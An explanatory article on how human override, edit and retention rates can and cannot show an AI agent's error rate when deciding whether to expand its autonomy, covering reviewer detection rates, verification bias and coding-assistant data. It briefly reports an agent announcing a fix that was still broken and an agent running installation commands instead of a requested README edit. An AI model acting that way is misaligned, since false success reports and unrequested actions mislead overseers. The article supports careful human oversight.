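# Human correction, edit and override rates as evidence for expanding an AI agent's autonomy

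## What counts as an override, and how are the rates computed?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in steps. It reads files or customer records, calls other software, checks the results and picks its next action. A coding agent edits a codebase and runs the tests, and a support agent drafts or sends replies to customers. Organisations usually introduce an agent through a staged rollout, in which each stage gives it more users or less supervision, and somebody decides at each stage whether to widen the release, hold it or withdraw it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and agents share, sets out a sequence of modes for such a rollout. In shadow mode the system records the agent's output but delivers none of it, in trial mode a person reviews every result, and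 in production mode people review only what the organisation's policy selects. A rollout can also go by customer group. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how an automated check took over most of the permission requests in the company's coding agent, first for individual and team plans from August 14, with enterprise customers to follow.

Before moving an agent up a stage, a team wants some measure of how well the agent works. Human reactions are easy to collect because users produce them just by using the product. Ordinary technical monitoring is a poor substitute, because an agent can run every command without a fault and still do the wrong job. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, includes an exchange in which the agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with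 a screenshot of the feature, still broken. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tests changes to the software around its models. Cursor tracks latency, tool calls and tool errors, but Heule and Katz write that these metrics don't settle whether the agent did a good job. For that, the company looks at how much of the agent's code users keep and at what users write next.

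### The events

An override is any human act that stops, rejects, changes, undoes or replaces something an agent did or proposed. Overrides happen at different times and come from different people. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs or actions that a person could have overridden.

| Event | What happens | When | Who usually acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
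| Acceptance (no override) | A person lets the output or proposed action stand | Mostly before it takes effect | User or employed reviewer |
| Rejection | A person refuses a draft or a proposed action | Before it takes effect | User or employed reviewer |
| Edit | A person changes the output and then uses it | Before a draft goes out, or after code is in place | User or employed reviewer |
| Interruption | A person stops the agent while it is working | During the work | User |
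| Takeover | A person does the rest of the task, or part of it | During the work or after it | User or employee |
| Handoff | A support bot passes the conversation to a human | During the work | The bot, or the customer who asks for a human |
| Undo | A person reverses an action just taken | Shortly after it | User |
| Later reversal | A person reverses or replaces the work days or weeks on | Long after it | User, colleague, or a third party whose complaint prompts the change |

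The timing of an override matters because an early one prevents the action's effect and a late one repairs it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, until auto mode arrived, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran commands or modified files. Rejecting a request therefore left the user's files unchanged. An interruption may come too late to prevent changes. In one SWE-chat session, a user asked for a README change, the agent started running installation commands instead, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

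Interruptions and rejections are harder to separate than the table suggests. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interruptions, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and move on to carrying it out, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all its tool calls. Those users were refusing a plan before any code changed. A team could reasonably count these events as rejections, which would lower its interruption rate.

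If a rule makes a support bot pass every refund above some amount to an employee, those handoffs are not overrides. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) therefore sorts an agent's work into five outcomes: the agent finished without review, a person reviewed and accepted the work, a person overrode it with their own answer, the system escalated it to a human by design, or somebody abandoned it midway. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an escalation rate for the by-design cases, the fraction of agent actions that the controls route to human approval. It sets a target band for this rate rather than minimising it, because the right amount of escalation depends on the organisation's policy and the threats it faces.

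Sources also define terms differently. In reports on its Auto-review mode, Cursor uses "interruption" to mean the system stopping to ask the user something, while SWE-chat uses it to mean the user stopping the agent, so two published interruption rates may count different events. CHAP uses "handoff" for any transfer of active work, including one employee passing a case to the next at a shift change.

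When a user moves on to the next feature without comment, Heule and Katz treat this as strong evidence that the agent did its job. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions, likewise treats outcomes that the real user let pass as implicitly accepted. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it merges two of the outcomes that *Adoption Telemetry* separates: work that a person checked and approved, and work that nobody checked. A low override rate may just mean inattentive review, which is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists it beside approvals per hour, review time per item, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

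Many systems cannot count overrides reliably. *Adoption Telemetry* points out that software has to link a later human action to an earlier agent output to recognise an override, and production systems often do not record that link. If an employee ignores the agent's draft and types a reply in another window, the two actions are logged as unconnected entries. If a customer complains three weeks later about a wrong refund, the complaint is also logged separately, probably in a different database. CHAP addresses this by storing each override as its own record, with the agent's original draft, the exact changes, the final version, the reviewer's name and the reason.

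### Choices that move a rate while the agent stays the same

A team first has to choose what to count, which can be characters, single actions, turns (one user message and everything the agent does in response) or whole tasks. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its coding assistant Copilot produced 20% more accepted and retained characters but a 12% higher acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that developers accepted. Both figures are correct, but character counts give long suggestions more weight and also grow when the tool offers more text.

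The override rate can change greatly depending on the unit counted. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of single permission prompts and 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which may well be true, but a plan also combines many decisions, and one bad step can lead a user to reject it. If a user rejected each prompt with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, about 46% of sessions with 20 prompts would contain at least one rejection (1 − 0.97²⁰). Real rejections probably cluster in a few troubled sessions, which would lower that figure.

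The override rate also depends on which events go into the numerator. In the SWE-chat data, users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back in words by redirecting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting both gives 50.2%. A language model assigned the pushback labels, and Baumann and colleagues warn that such labels contain mistakes. Their "correction" category also includes messages where the user supplies information the agent never had, so a good part of the 45.7% may involve no error by the agent.

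The choice of denominator affects the rate at least as much. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into the user's commit, the saved version of the code. Excluding lines that the agent itself rewrote along the way raises the figure to 65.4%. The first rate measures how much of the agent's effort ended up being useful. Only the second is very informative about human overrides, because it measures how much of the agent's finished work the human kept.

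Some items never reach the denominator. When a developer abandons the agent's output, the session log usually isn't committed, so it is missing from SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues report an average session success score of 73.2 out of 100, but calculate that it would fall to 65.9 if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. GitHub notes that the charts in its Copilot usage dashboard also leave out command-line use. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, so those sessions add nothing to the numerator or denominator of a per-prompt rejection rate.

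Where software decides which outputs a person sees, its settings determine the denominator of the override rate per reviewed task. *READY or Not* (2026) formalises the usual arrangement. Each finished result has a score *s*, such as the agent's confidence, and the system releases the result without review if *s* is at or above a threshold *τ*. The share released is *c(τ)* = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ*), and the remaining 1 − *c(τ)* goes to a human. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks the system sends the 100 with the lowest scores to reviewers, who override 40. The team then raises the threshold so that reviewers see 300. The extra 200 have higher scores, and reviewers override only 20 of them. The override rate per reviewed task falls from 40% to 20%, while the rate per task handled rises from 4% to 6%, even though the agent has not changed.

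The time window is how long the team waits before it counts overrides. Cursor's Keep Rate, as Heule and Katz define it, is the fraction of the agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Such a measure mostly falls as the interval grows, because people keep deleting and replacing code and seldom restore it. Comparing last month's agent with this week's therefore favours the newer one unless both are measured over the same number of days. SWE-chat stops counting at the commit, so it misses a fix that a colleague makes the following week.

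Matching old text to new is another source of error, because a line deleted from one file may reappear in another. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions of agent-written code by hand and found that 92 did not come back in any form, 4 came back with few changes, and 4 came back with some resemblance to the committed code.

Finally, the team has to decide whether small edits count. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a share that a team can compare across short and long messages. However, edit distance does not measure how much the meaning changed. Changing "We can now refund you" to "We can not refund you" takes one substitution, a distance of 1, and reverses the meaning, whereas replacing the greeting "Hi" with "Good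 morning" has a distance of 11 and changes nothing of substance. A rule that ignores all edits below some distance could therefore discard the serious correction and keep the cosmetic one.

CHAP tries to record this distinction directly by letting reviewers mark an edit as either refining the agent's decision or substituting a different one. Frequent refining edits suggest that the agent decides correctly but expresses its decisions badly, while frequent substituting edits suggest that it decides wrongly, which calls for a different fix. The flag depends on the reviewer's judgement, though, and the draft leaves its exact meaning open. In the draft's sample record, a reviewer softens the tone of a reply about a damaged order and adds that she has requested a goodwill credit for the customer. The record classes the edit as refining, but many support managers would call the credit a new decision.

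### One log, many rates

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 replies to customer emails. Support staff send 640 of them unchanged, send 200 after an edit, open and discard 60, and never open the remaining 100. Of the 200 edits, 80 changed only the greeting.

| What the team counts | Calculation | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent unchanged, out of all drafts | 640 / 1,000 | 64% |
| Sent unchanged, out of opened drafts | 640 / 900 | 71% |
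| Sent with or without edits, out of all drafts | 840 / 1,000 | 84% |
| Sent with or without edits, out of opened drafts | 840 / 900 | 93% |
| Edited or discarded, out of opened drafts | 260 / 900 | 29% |
| The same, without the 80 greeting edits | 180 / 900 | 20% |

How to count the 100 unopened drafts depends on why nobody opened them. If the customers had withdrawn their questions, staff had no reason to open the drafts, and it is fair to leave them out. If staff answered those customers by hand, they replaced the agent's work without reading it. That fits the definition of an override, and the rate becomes 360 out of 1,000, or 36%. The log has to record which happened, and it can do so only if the software links the handwritten replies to the drafts.

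The override rate can also change depending on when it is counted. Suppose 30 customers who received an unchanged draft write back within a week to point out a mistake, and an employee sends each of them a corrected answer. Those 30 drafts count as acceptances on the day they are sent but as reversals a week later, which raises the override rate among opened drafts from 29% to 32%. A usable entry in a rollout record would read, "290 of 900 opened drafts overridden, greeting edits included, counted one week after sending."

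## What can an override rate tell us about the error rate?

The entry "290 of 900 opened drafts overridden" records what the support staff did. A manager deciding whether the agent may send replies on its own wants to know how many of the drafts were wrong. That number could be higher or lower than 290, because staff changed some correct drafts and sent others with mistakes nobody noticed.

### From errors to overrides

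Consider only outputs that a person reviewed, and suppose an independent standard sorts each one into wrong or correct. The error rate *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong. The detection rate *d* is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate *f* is the share of the correct outputs that the reviewer overrides anyway. Overridden errors therefore make up *e·d* of all outputs, and needless overrides make up (1 − *e*)·*f*. Every override is one or the other, so the override rate *r* is their sum:

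*r* = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the errors and overrides 3% of the correct outputs. That makes 50 + 27 = 77 overrides, or 7.7%. Solving the equation for the error rate gives

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

and the example comes out right: (7.7% − 3%) / (50% − 3%) = 10%.

Medicine has used this correction for decades, because a screening test also misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), whose abstract calls the frequency of positive tests a "bad estimate" of how common a disease is. Epidemiologists call *d* the test's sensitivity, 1 − *f* its specificity, and the formula for *e* the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the formula in the same form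 as above to estimate how often a language model fails when another model does the grading. Both uses require measuring *d* and *f* separately, on cases whose true status is known.

### Very different agents with the same rate

If we don't know *d* and *f*, the override rate is compatible with almost any error rate. In the two examples below, each agent's reviewers override 1% of correct outputs.

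| Per 1,000 reviewed outputs | Agent with 2% errors, reviewers catch 90% | Agent with 14% errors, reviewers catch 13.6% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 140 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 18 | 19 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 10 | 9 |
| All overrides | 28 | 28 |
| Errors that got through | 2 | 121 |

The 13.6% is a measured value: it is the share of planted dangerous commands that paid testers refused in an experiment by Anthropic.

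A manager couldn't tell the agents apart by checking whether each of the 28 overrides was justified, because roughly two thirds are justified in both cases. The agents differ in the 972 outputs that reviewers accepted, and nobody has checked those a second time.

Auditing the overrides gives the manager a minimum error rate. Each justified override corrects an error, so the error rate is at least *e·d*, the justified overrides as a share of everything reviewed. The audit can't give a maximum, because reviewers may have missed any number of other errors. A high rate of justified overrides is therefore good evidence that an agent isn't ready for less supervision, but a low rate is only weak evidence that it is.

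Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. The next table shows the error rate this override rate implies under different assumptions.

| Detection rate | No false overrides | 1% false overrides | 2% false overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 13.6% | 22.1% | 15.9% | 8.6% |

If reviewers override 3% of correct outputs, the implied error rate is zero in every row. I would not take 15.9% as an estimate of how often Claude Code proposes a dangerous command, because Anthropic thinks most prompts cover safe, routine commands, and a user may refuse a harmless command after a change of mind. But the 3% figure doesn't rule out 15.9%, and doing so would take other evidence.

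When errors are rare, a small change in *f* can greatly change the estimated error rate. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for these gives a prevalence of 2.4%, so more than half of the positives were probably false. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. A team that estimates *f* from a few dozen correct outputs would face similar uncertainty.

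The raw override rate can also overstate or understate the error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader inflates a low true rate and deflates a high one. If reviewers override a share *d* of the agent's errors and a share *f* of its correct outputs, the override rate equals the error rate when the error rate is *f* / (1 − *d* + *f*). With 1% false overrides and 90% detection, that is about 9%, so the override rate overstates the error rate of most decent agents. With 13.6% detection, it is about 1.1%, so the override rate understates the error rate of almost any agent.

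### Why a falling rate has three explanations

Suppose the override rate drops from 7.7% to 5.9% over a quarter. The agent may have improved, reviewers may have become less careful, or users may have stopped changing things that were fine. The table starts from the earlier example, with 10% errors, 50% detection and 3% false overrides, and shows how much each quantity would have to change on its own to produce this drop.

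| Per 1,000 reviewed outputs | Start | Better agent (*e* falls to 6.2%) | Weaker review (*d* falls to 32%) | More tolerant users (*f* falls to 1%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | 7.7% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Overrides that fixed a real error | 50 of 77 (65%) | 31 of 59 (53%) | 32 of 59 (54%) | 50 of 59 (85%) |
| Errors among accepted outputs | 50 of 923 (5.4%) | 31 of 941 (3.3%) | 68 of 941 (7.2%) | 50 of 941 (5.3%) |

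If the override rate falls because reviewers have become more tolerant, the needless overrides disappear and most of those that remain are justified. If it falls because the agent's work has improved or because review has weakened, the remaining overrides look almost the same in either case. To tell these two apart, someone has to check a sample of accepted outputs, where errors become rarer if the work has improved and more common if review has weakened.

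Review times and later complaints or reversals can help explain a falling override rate. If reviewers have stopped reading, they probably spend less time on each item they accept, and more mistakes come back later as complaints or reversals. If the agent has improved, complaints should fall along with overrides. Shorter review times alone are ambiguous, because better drafts are also quicker to read.

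Users can also tolerate real errors. Once they get used to a small recurring mistake, they stop correcting it, which lowers *d* even though they read as closely as before. Whether that matters depends on whom the mistake affects. A developer may reasonably accept clumsy variable names in her own script, but a support employee who lets a slightly wrong delivery date go out is accepting an error that affects the customer.

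Review can also weaken quickly. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For an agent with a 10% error rate and a 1% false override rate, that drop alone would cut the override rate from 2.6% to 1.4%.

A rollout rule based on a falling rate will expand autonomy whichever of the three explanations is true. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes letting an agent work more independently on a skill when people correct less of its output than they did three review periods earlier and the correction rate is below a set limit. It also requires a person's authorisation and, where a validated automatic scorer exists, a passing score. Because inattentive review also lowers the rate, the paper recommends monitoring reviewers with seeded errors, which are known mistakes occasionally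 placed among ordinary items.

### When reviewers override good and bad output alike

The formula divides by *d* − *f*, so it fails when the two are equal. A user who refuses 3% of prompts at random, perhaps out of habit, refuses 3% of the good commands and 3% of the bad ones, so her override rate is 3% no matter how often the agent is wrong. Edwards and colleagues similarly point out that if a medical test is as likely to flag healthy people as sick ones, its results carry no information about how common the disease is.

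Reviewers can come close to this without being careless. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos, after the researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones. The reviewers marked disagreement with 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones, which is a usable gap. They had also scored the videos themselves beforehand and could revise their own scores after seeing the AI's. They did so in 21% of the cases where the AI score was wrong and 17% of the cases where it was correct. Revising one's own score isn't quite the same as overriding the AI's. But if a product logged only these revisions, the logged rate would rise from 17% to 21% as the AI went from never wrong to always wrong, and ordinary week-to-week noise would hide most of that change.

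The estimate becomes unreliable well before *d* falls to *f*, because its random error grows in proportion to 1/(*d* − *f*). For example, if a team reviews 1,000 outputs, with a 3% override rate and a 1% false override rate, and knows *d* and *f* exactly, then 90% detection implies an error rate of 2.2% ± 1.2 percentage points (a 95% interval). With 13.6% detection the implied error rate is 15.9% ± 8 points, and with 5% detection it is 50% ± 26 points. In practice the team also has to estimate *d* and *f*, which widens all three intervals.

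Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting this gap, which statisticians call Youden's *J*, before anyone relies on a corrected figure. He also warns against measuring it for one model and reusing it for another. A language model grading biology answers had a gap of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. When he reused a gap this way, one of his comparisons ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. Those graders were AI systems, but I see no reason why human reviewers would avoid this problem, since a new version of an agent can easily make mistakes that are harder to spot.

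Suppose the old agent has a 4% error rate, reviewers catch half of its errors, and the false override rate is 1%. The override rate is then 3.0%. The new agent has a 5% error rate, but its errors are subtler and reviewers catch only 30% of them, so the override rate falls to about 2.5%. A team that applies the old detection rate to the new agent would estimate its error rate at about 3% and wrongly conclude that it is better than the old one.

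### When people review only the doubtful cases

The formula estimates the error rate only for outputs that somebody reviewed. Suppose support staff open only the 200 drafts out of 1,000 that look doubtful, and that 20% of those are wrong, compared with 3% of the other 800. Staff catch 90% of the errors they see and override 1% of the correct drafts. The override rate among opened drafts is then 18.8%, from which the formula correctly gives an error rate of 20% for those drafts. Over all 1,000 drafts, the override rate is 3.8% and the true error rate is 6.4%. The log has no record of the 24 errors in the unopened drafts.

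A related problem arises when a team tries to measure the detection rate. Begg and Greenes analysed it for medical tests in 1983, and it now goes by the name verification bias. Doctors usually order a definitive examination only for patients whose test came back positive, so they seldom discover the cases the test missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a made-up example of 500 patients screened for cancer by imaging:

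| Image | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease | Expected if all had a biopsy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, imaging caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Scaling the results up to all 500 patients gives 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

The same calculation applies to an agent if patients stand for agent outputs, abnormal images for overrides and biopsies for independent checks. A team that mostly investigates overridden outputs will believe that its reviewers catch 91% of errors when they catch 57%, and that they override 42% of correct outputs when they override 9%. Putting the two biased figures into the formula with the 20% override rate gives an error rate of −44%. Edwards and colleagues point out that a result below 0% or above 100% means that the observed rate could not have come from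 those values of *d* and *f*, but biased inputs won't always give an impossible result. The corrected figures give 23%, which matches 117 in 500.

The scaling-up method comes from Begg and Greenes and has two weaknesses that matter for agents. The first is that its result depends heavily on a few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal images had found two cases instead of five, the corrected detection rate would be 77%, and with none it would be 100%. A team that checks 40 accepted outputs and finds no errors would therefore calculate a 100% detection rate, but this is weak evidence that its reviewers catch every error.

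The method also assumes that only the test result influenced who got a biopsy. In offices, other things usually influence which work people recheck, such as a colleague's hunch or a customer's complaint. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that when doctors refer patients for reasons besides the test result, even the estimated shares of positive and negative results that are correct become biased.

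A closely related problem in machine learning is called the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses the example of judges' pretrial release decisions, where the outcome is recorded for only some defendants and the judge may have acted on information that is not in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers for that situation. To get a single number, it has to assume that the recorded data account for the selection and that every kind of case has some chance of being selected. A system that sends only low-confidence outputs to reviewers meets the first condition, because the confidence score is recorded, but fails the second, because reviewers never see high-confidence outputs.

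Verification bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26% had the bias without their authors recognising it.

### When there is no single detection rate

The formula needs a clear standard of error. If the organisation in the support example treats a wrong greeting as an error, the 80 greeting edits are corrections and count towards *d*. Otherwise, they are false overrides and count towards *f*, so the same log gives a different error rate. Some fields lack an agreed standard. Before seeing any AI scores, the experts in the study by Dong and colleagues agreed only moderately with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers dropped 8 of their 34 planted errors because expert consensus was unclear or the video alone couldn't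 settle the matter. The study's 44% detection rate therefore applies to errors that a viewer could verify, and the rate may well be lower for less clear-cut ones.

The share of errors that reviewers catch may also depend on the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer of financial briefs looked up more figures when its instructions gave a higher error rate. The experiment did not involve people, but if human reviewers behave similarly, they will check less as an agent improves, and the override rate will fall faster than the error rate.

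The formula also uses one detection rate for all errors. This works as long as *d* is the average for the current mix of errors, but the mix can change. Reviewers in the EduPanel study caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Larger errors were easier to see in that study, which is safer than the reverse.

Some serious errors are very hard for a reviewer to notice. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI in legal work, distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. A lawyer can look up a citation, but nothing in the draft points to a missing precedent, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. AI reviewers also have trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*,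 planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. Seven of the errors got past every system, and all seven were omissions.

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of trivial errors and 5% of grave ones, and override 1% of correct outputs. The old agent makes 90 trivial errors and 10 grave ones per 1,000 outputs, so its override rate is about 6.4% and reviewers catch 54.5% of its errors. An update cuts trivial errors to 30 per 1,000 but raises grave ones to 30, and the override rate falls to 2.9%. If the team corrects for the old agent's 54.5% detection rate and the 1% of correct outputs that reviewers override, it estimates that the error rate fell from 10% to 3.5%. The true error rate is now 6%, and reviewers miss about 29 grave errors per 1,000 outputs, up from about 10.

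## What do acceptance and retention rates show about coding assistants?

Early coding assistants, such as GitHub's Copilot, offered completions in grey text ahead of the cursor, which a developer could accept with one key press or ignore by continuing to type. The editor logs every suggestion and key press, so the acceptance rate takes almost no effort to collect.

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub (2022) asked Copilot users how productive they felt and matched the answers to usage logs. Acceptance rate tracked the answers better than measures of how long accepted code stayed in the file. This gave companies a reason to trust acceptance rate, but the study measured only perceived productivity. Someone who enjoys the tool probably accepts more suggestions and also reports being more productive, and the link could hold even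 if much of the accepted code were wrong.

### Why teams began to count what stays

A developer can accept a completion before reading it properly and delete it ten seconds later, and the log still counts it as accepted. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) cites logs from about 1,000 Google developers, collected by Nam and colleagues (2025). After accepting an AI edit, those developers changed the code by hand 62% of the time and prompted the tool again 12% of the time.

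Agents make acceptance rates even less informative, because an agent can write several hundred lines across a dozen files before the user looks at any of them. One click may then cover hundreds of decisions, and if permission prompts are switched off, there may be no click. A team can still observe the state of the code afterwards.

Cursor's Keep Rate is a retention rate of this kind. According to Heule and Katz, it falls when users adjust the code by hand and when they have to send the agent back to fix it. Heule and Katz pair it with a language model that judges from the user's next messages whether the user was satisfied. A pasted stack trace, the error listing a crashed program prints, is a reliable sign of failure.

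Keep Rate and user complaints each reveal problems that the other misses. If a user complains about a crash and the agent fixes it by adding ten lines and deleting none, the original code still counts as kept, but the complaint is on record. If the user deletes all the code without complaining and writes her own version, the Keep Rate drops. Neither measure detects a bug that the user never runs into.

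The message check also adds errors. Heule and Katz don't report its accuracy, but Baumann and colleagues tested a similar classifier for SWE-chat. It matched the human labels on 67% of prompts when choosing among four categories and on 79% when deciding only whether the user was pushing back. Two human annotators working independently agreed on 89% and 94% of prompts for the same two tasks.

Cursor mostly uses these measures to compare variants of its software that run side by side on real usage, which is much safer than comparing one quarter with the next. Both groups of users work in the same weeks, with the same habits and patience, so those influences largely cancel out. In one such test, Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, found a negligible difference in quality, and dropped the idea. Even in these tests, a variant would score better if its mistakes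 were harder to see.

### Kept whole or deleted

Liang and colleagues built DECODE, a dataset that tracks code completions after developers accept them. The data come from a VS Code extension that gives developers access to many models and saves the open file whenever the developer pauses for a second. They traced each accepted completion through later versions of its file, which produced 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers, covering 5,831 completions by 20 models.

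Developers abandoned 31% of these completions within 15 minutes. The first edit removed the completion 21% of the time, and when the first edit was a small customisation, the next one was a removal 23% of the time. By the end, developers tended to have kept either all of the AI code or none of it. In 36% of cases, they had written less than 5% of the final code themselves.

An acceptance rate can therefore overstate use by a good deal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, cite an earlier Copilot study in which developers rejected about 70% of suggestions. If they kept the other 30% at DECODE's rate, about 21% of the suggestions shown would still be there after 15 minutes. This estimate is rough because DECODE's 31% applies only to completions that the researchers could trace. Their sample fell from 4,110 developers to 1,141,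 and completions that nobody touched again may be under-represented.

A language model also sorted the edits by type.

| Type of edit | Share of edits | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing what the code does | 56% | Adding a method, changing the logic |
| Improving quality | 14% | Fixing a syntax error, adding comments |
| Customising | 10% | Renaming a variable, changing the text to print |
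| Removing the completion | 9% | Deleting it or commenting it out |

The listed shares add up to 89%. How many of these edits corrected an error is unknown. A developer who changes the logic may be fixing a mistake, or may be building the next feature on code that was fine. Renaming a variable is usually a matter of taste. A retention rate based on changed characters counts all of these edits as losses.

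Retention looks like a weak basis for ranking models. The difference among the 20 models in how much of their code survived was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but the effect size was 0.002, meaning that the choice of model explains about 0.2% of the variation in how much of a completion remained. The models may have been about equally good at short completions, or retention may depend so much on the developer and the task that it hardly shows real differences between models.

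### More surviving code, more security findings

DECODE covers completions of the code around the cursor, while SWE-chat covers agents that work through whole tasks in public repositories whose developers opted in to session logging. In SWE-chat's September 2026 version, people kept 59.4% of the agents' lines and deleted 29.8% before committing. They deleted far more lines than they rewrote by hand, so people seem to mostly keep or discard agents' code too, rather than edit it.

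Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by who wrote the committed code. In 41.1% of sessions, which they call vibe coding, the agent wrote more than 99% of it. In another 33.9%, which they call collaborative, the person and the agent both contributed. They ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known insecure patterns, on each repository before and after every commit and counted the new findings.

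| | Vibe coding | Collaborative | Human-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent code surviving into the commit | 65.0% | 55.9% | not applicable |
| New security findings per 1,000 committed lines | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Users kept more of the agent's code in the sessions that introduced about three times as many security findings per line. Baumann and colleagues warn against interpreting the higher survival causally, because the agent's output may have been better targeted or the users may have scrutinised it less. The security result makes the second explanation more plausible but doesn't settle the matter, since the rates are unadjusted and people may vibe-code different kinds of projects. A finding also isn't necessarily an exploitable vulnerability, as two scanner rules account for 46% of all findings, one about how automated build scripts refer to outside components and one about file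 paths in JavaScript.

The way the sessions are sorted also produces part of the survival gap. If a user replaces 50 of the agent's lines with 50 of her own, survival falls and the session moves from the vibe-coding group to the collaborative one. Sessions with heavy replacement therefore can't pull down the vibe-coding figure. For the same reason, a session whose agent code was all thrown away counts as human-only, and the survival figures exclude that group.

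If vibe coders had deleted every line with a security flaw, their survival rate would have fallen from 65.0% to about 64.97%, given 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines and assuming one line per finding. A retention rate counted in lines gives a harmless comment the same weight as a flaw that lets an attacker run commands, so rare, serious errors have almost no effect on it, whether or not people catch them.

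Trends in survival are also hard to interpret. SWE-chat reported a survival rate of 44.3% in its April 2026 version and 59.4% in its September version. Over the same months, the dataset grew from 205 repositories to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. Vibe coding also became more common, which by itself raises the average. But at September's rates, even a complete switch from collaborative to vibe coding would explain only 9.1 points of the 15.1-point rise. The rest may be due to better agents, or to newer users who are easier to please.

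### Who accepts

Jiang and colleagues compared accepted and rejected suggestions on some 50 features, using about 66,000 logged suggestions from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted more in the preceding week, on projects where colleagues had accepted more. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in length, similarity to the surrounding code or generation time.

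The researchers then trained a small model to predict each decision from 12 features, none of which describes the suggestion on offer. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 92.2% of the time. (Its 97.3% on the unbalanced test set is less impressive than it looks. The reported figures imply that developers accepted only about a tenth of those suggestions, so always predicting rejection would score about 90%.)

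Quality still matters. Jiang and colleagues think that the match between a suggestion and what the developer wants matters most, but the log doesn't record what the developer wants. A history of accepting may also reflect quality, because some people work on code that the model handles well. Even so, a large part of any group's acceptance rate depends on who is in the group, which can make rates misleading during a rollout. Suppose the 20 most eager of 100 developers try an assistant first and accept 40% of suggestions, and the other 80 would accept 20%. When everyone gets the tool and sees equally many suggestions, the rate drops from 40% to 24%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Tracking the same 20 people through both stages avoids mistaking the change in users for a decline in the assistant.

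Among the features of the moment, only the editor version mattered, and users accepted more suggestions on older versions. The company attributes this to changes in libraries since the model's training data were collected. If that is right, the falling acceptance rate is a real warning that an unchanged model's suggestions fit current code less well.

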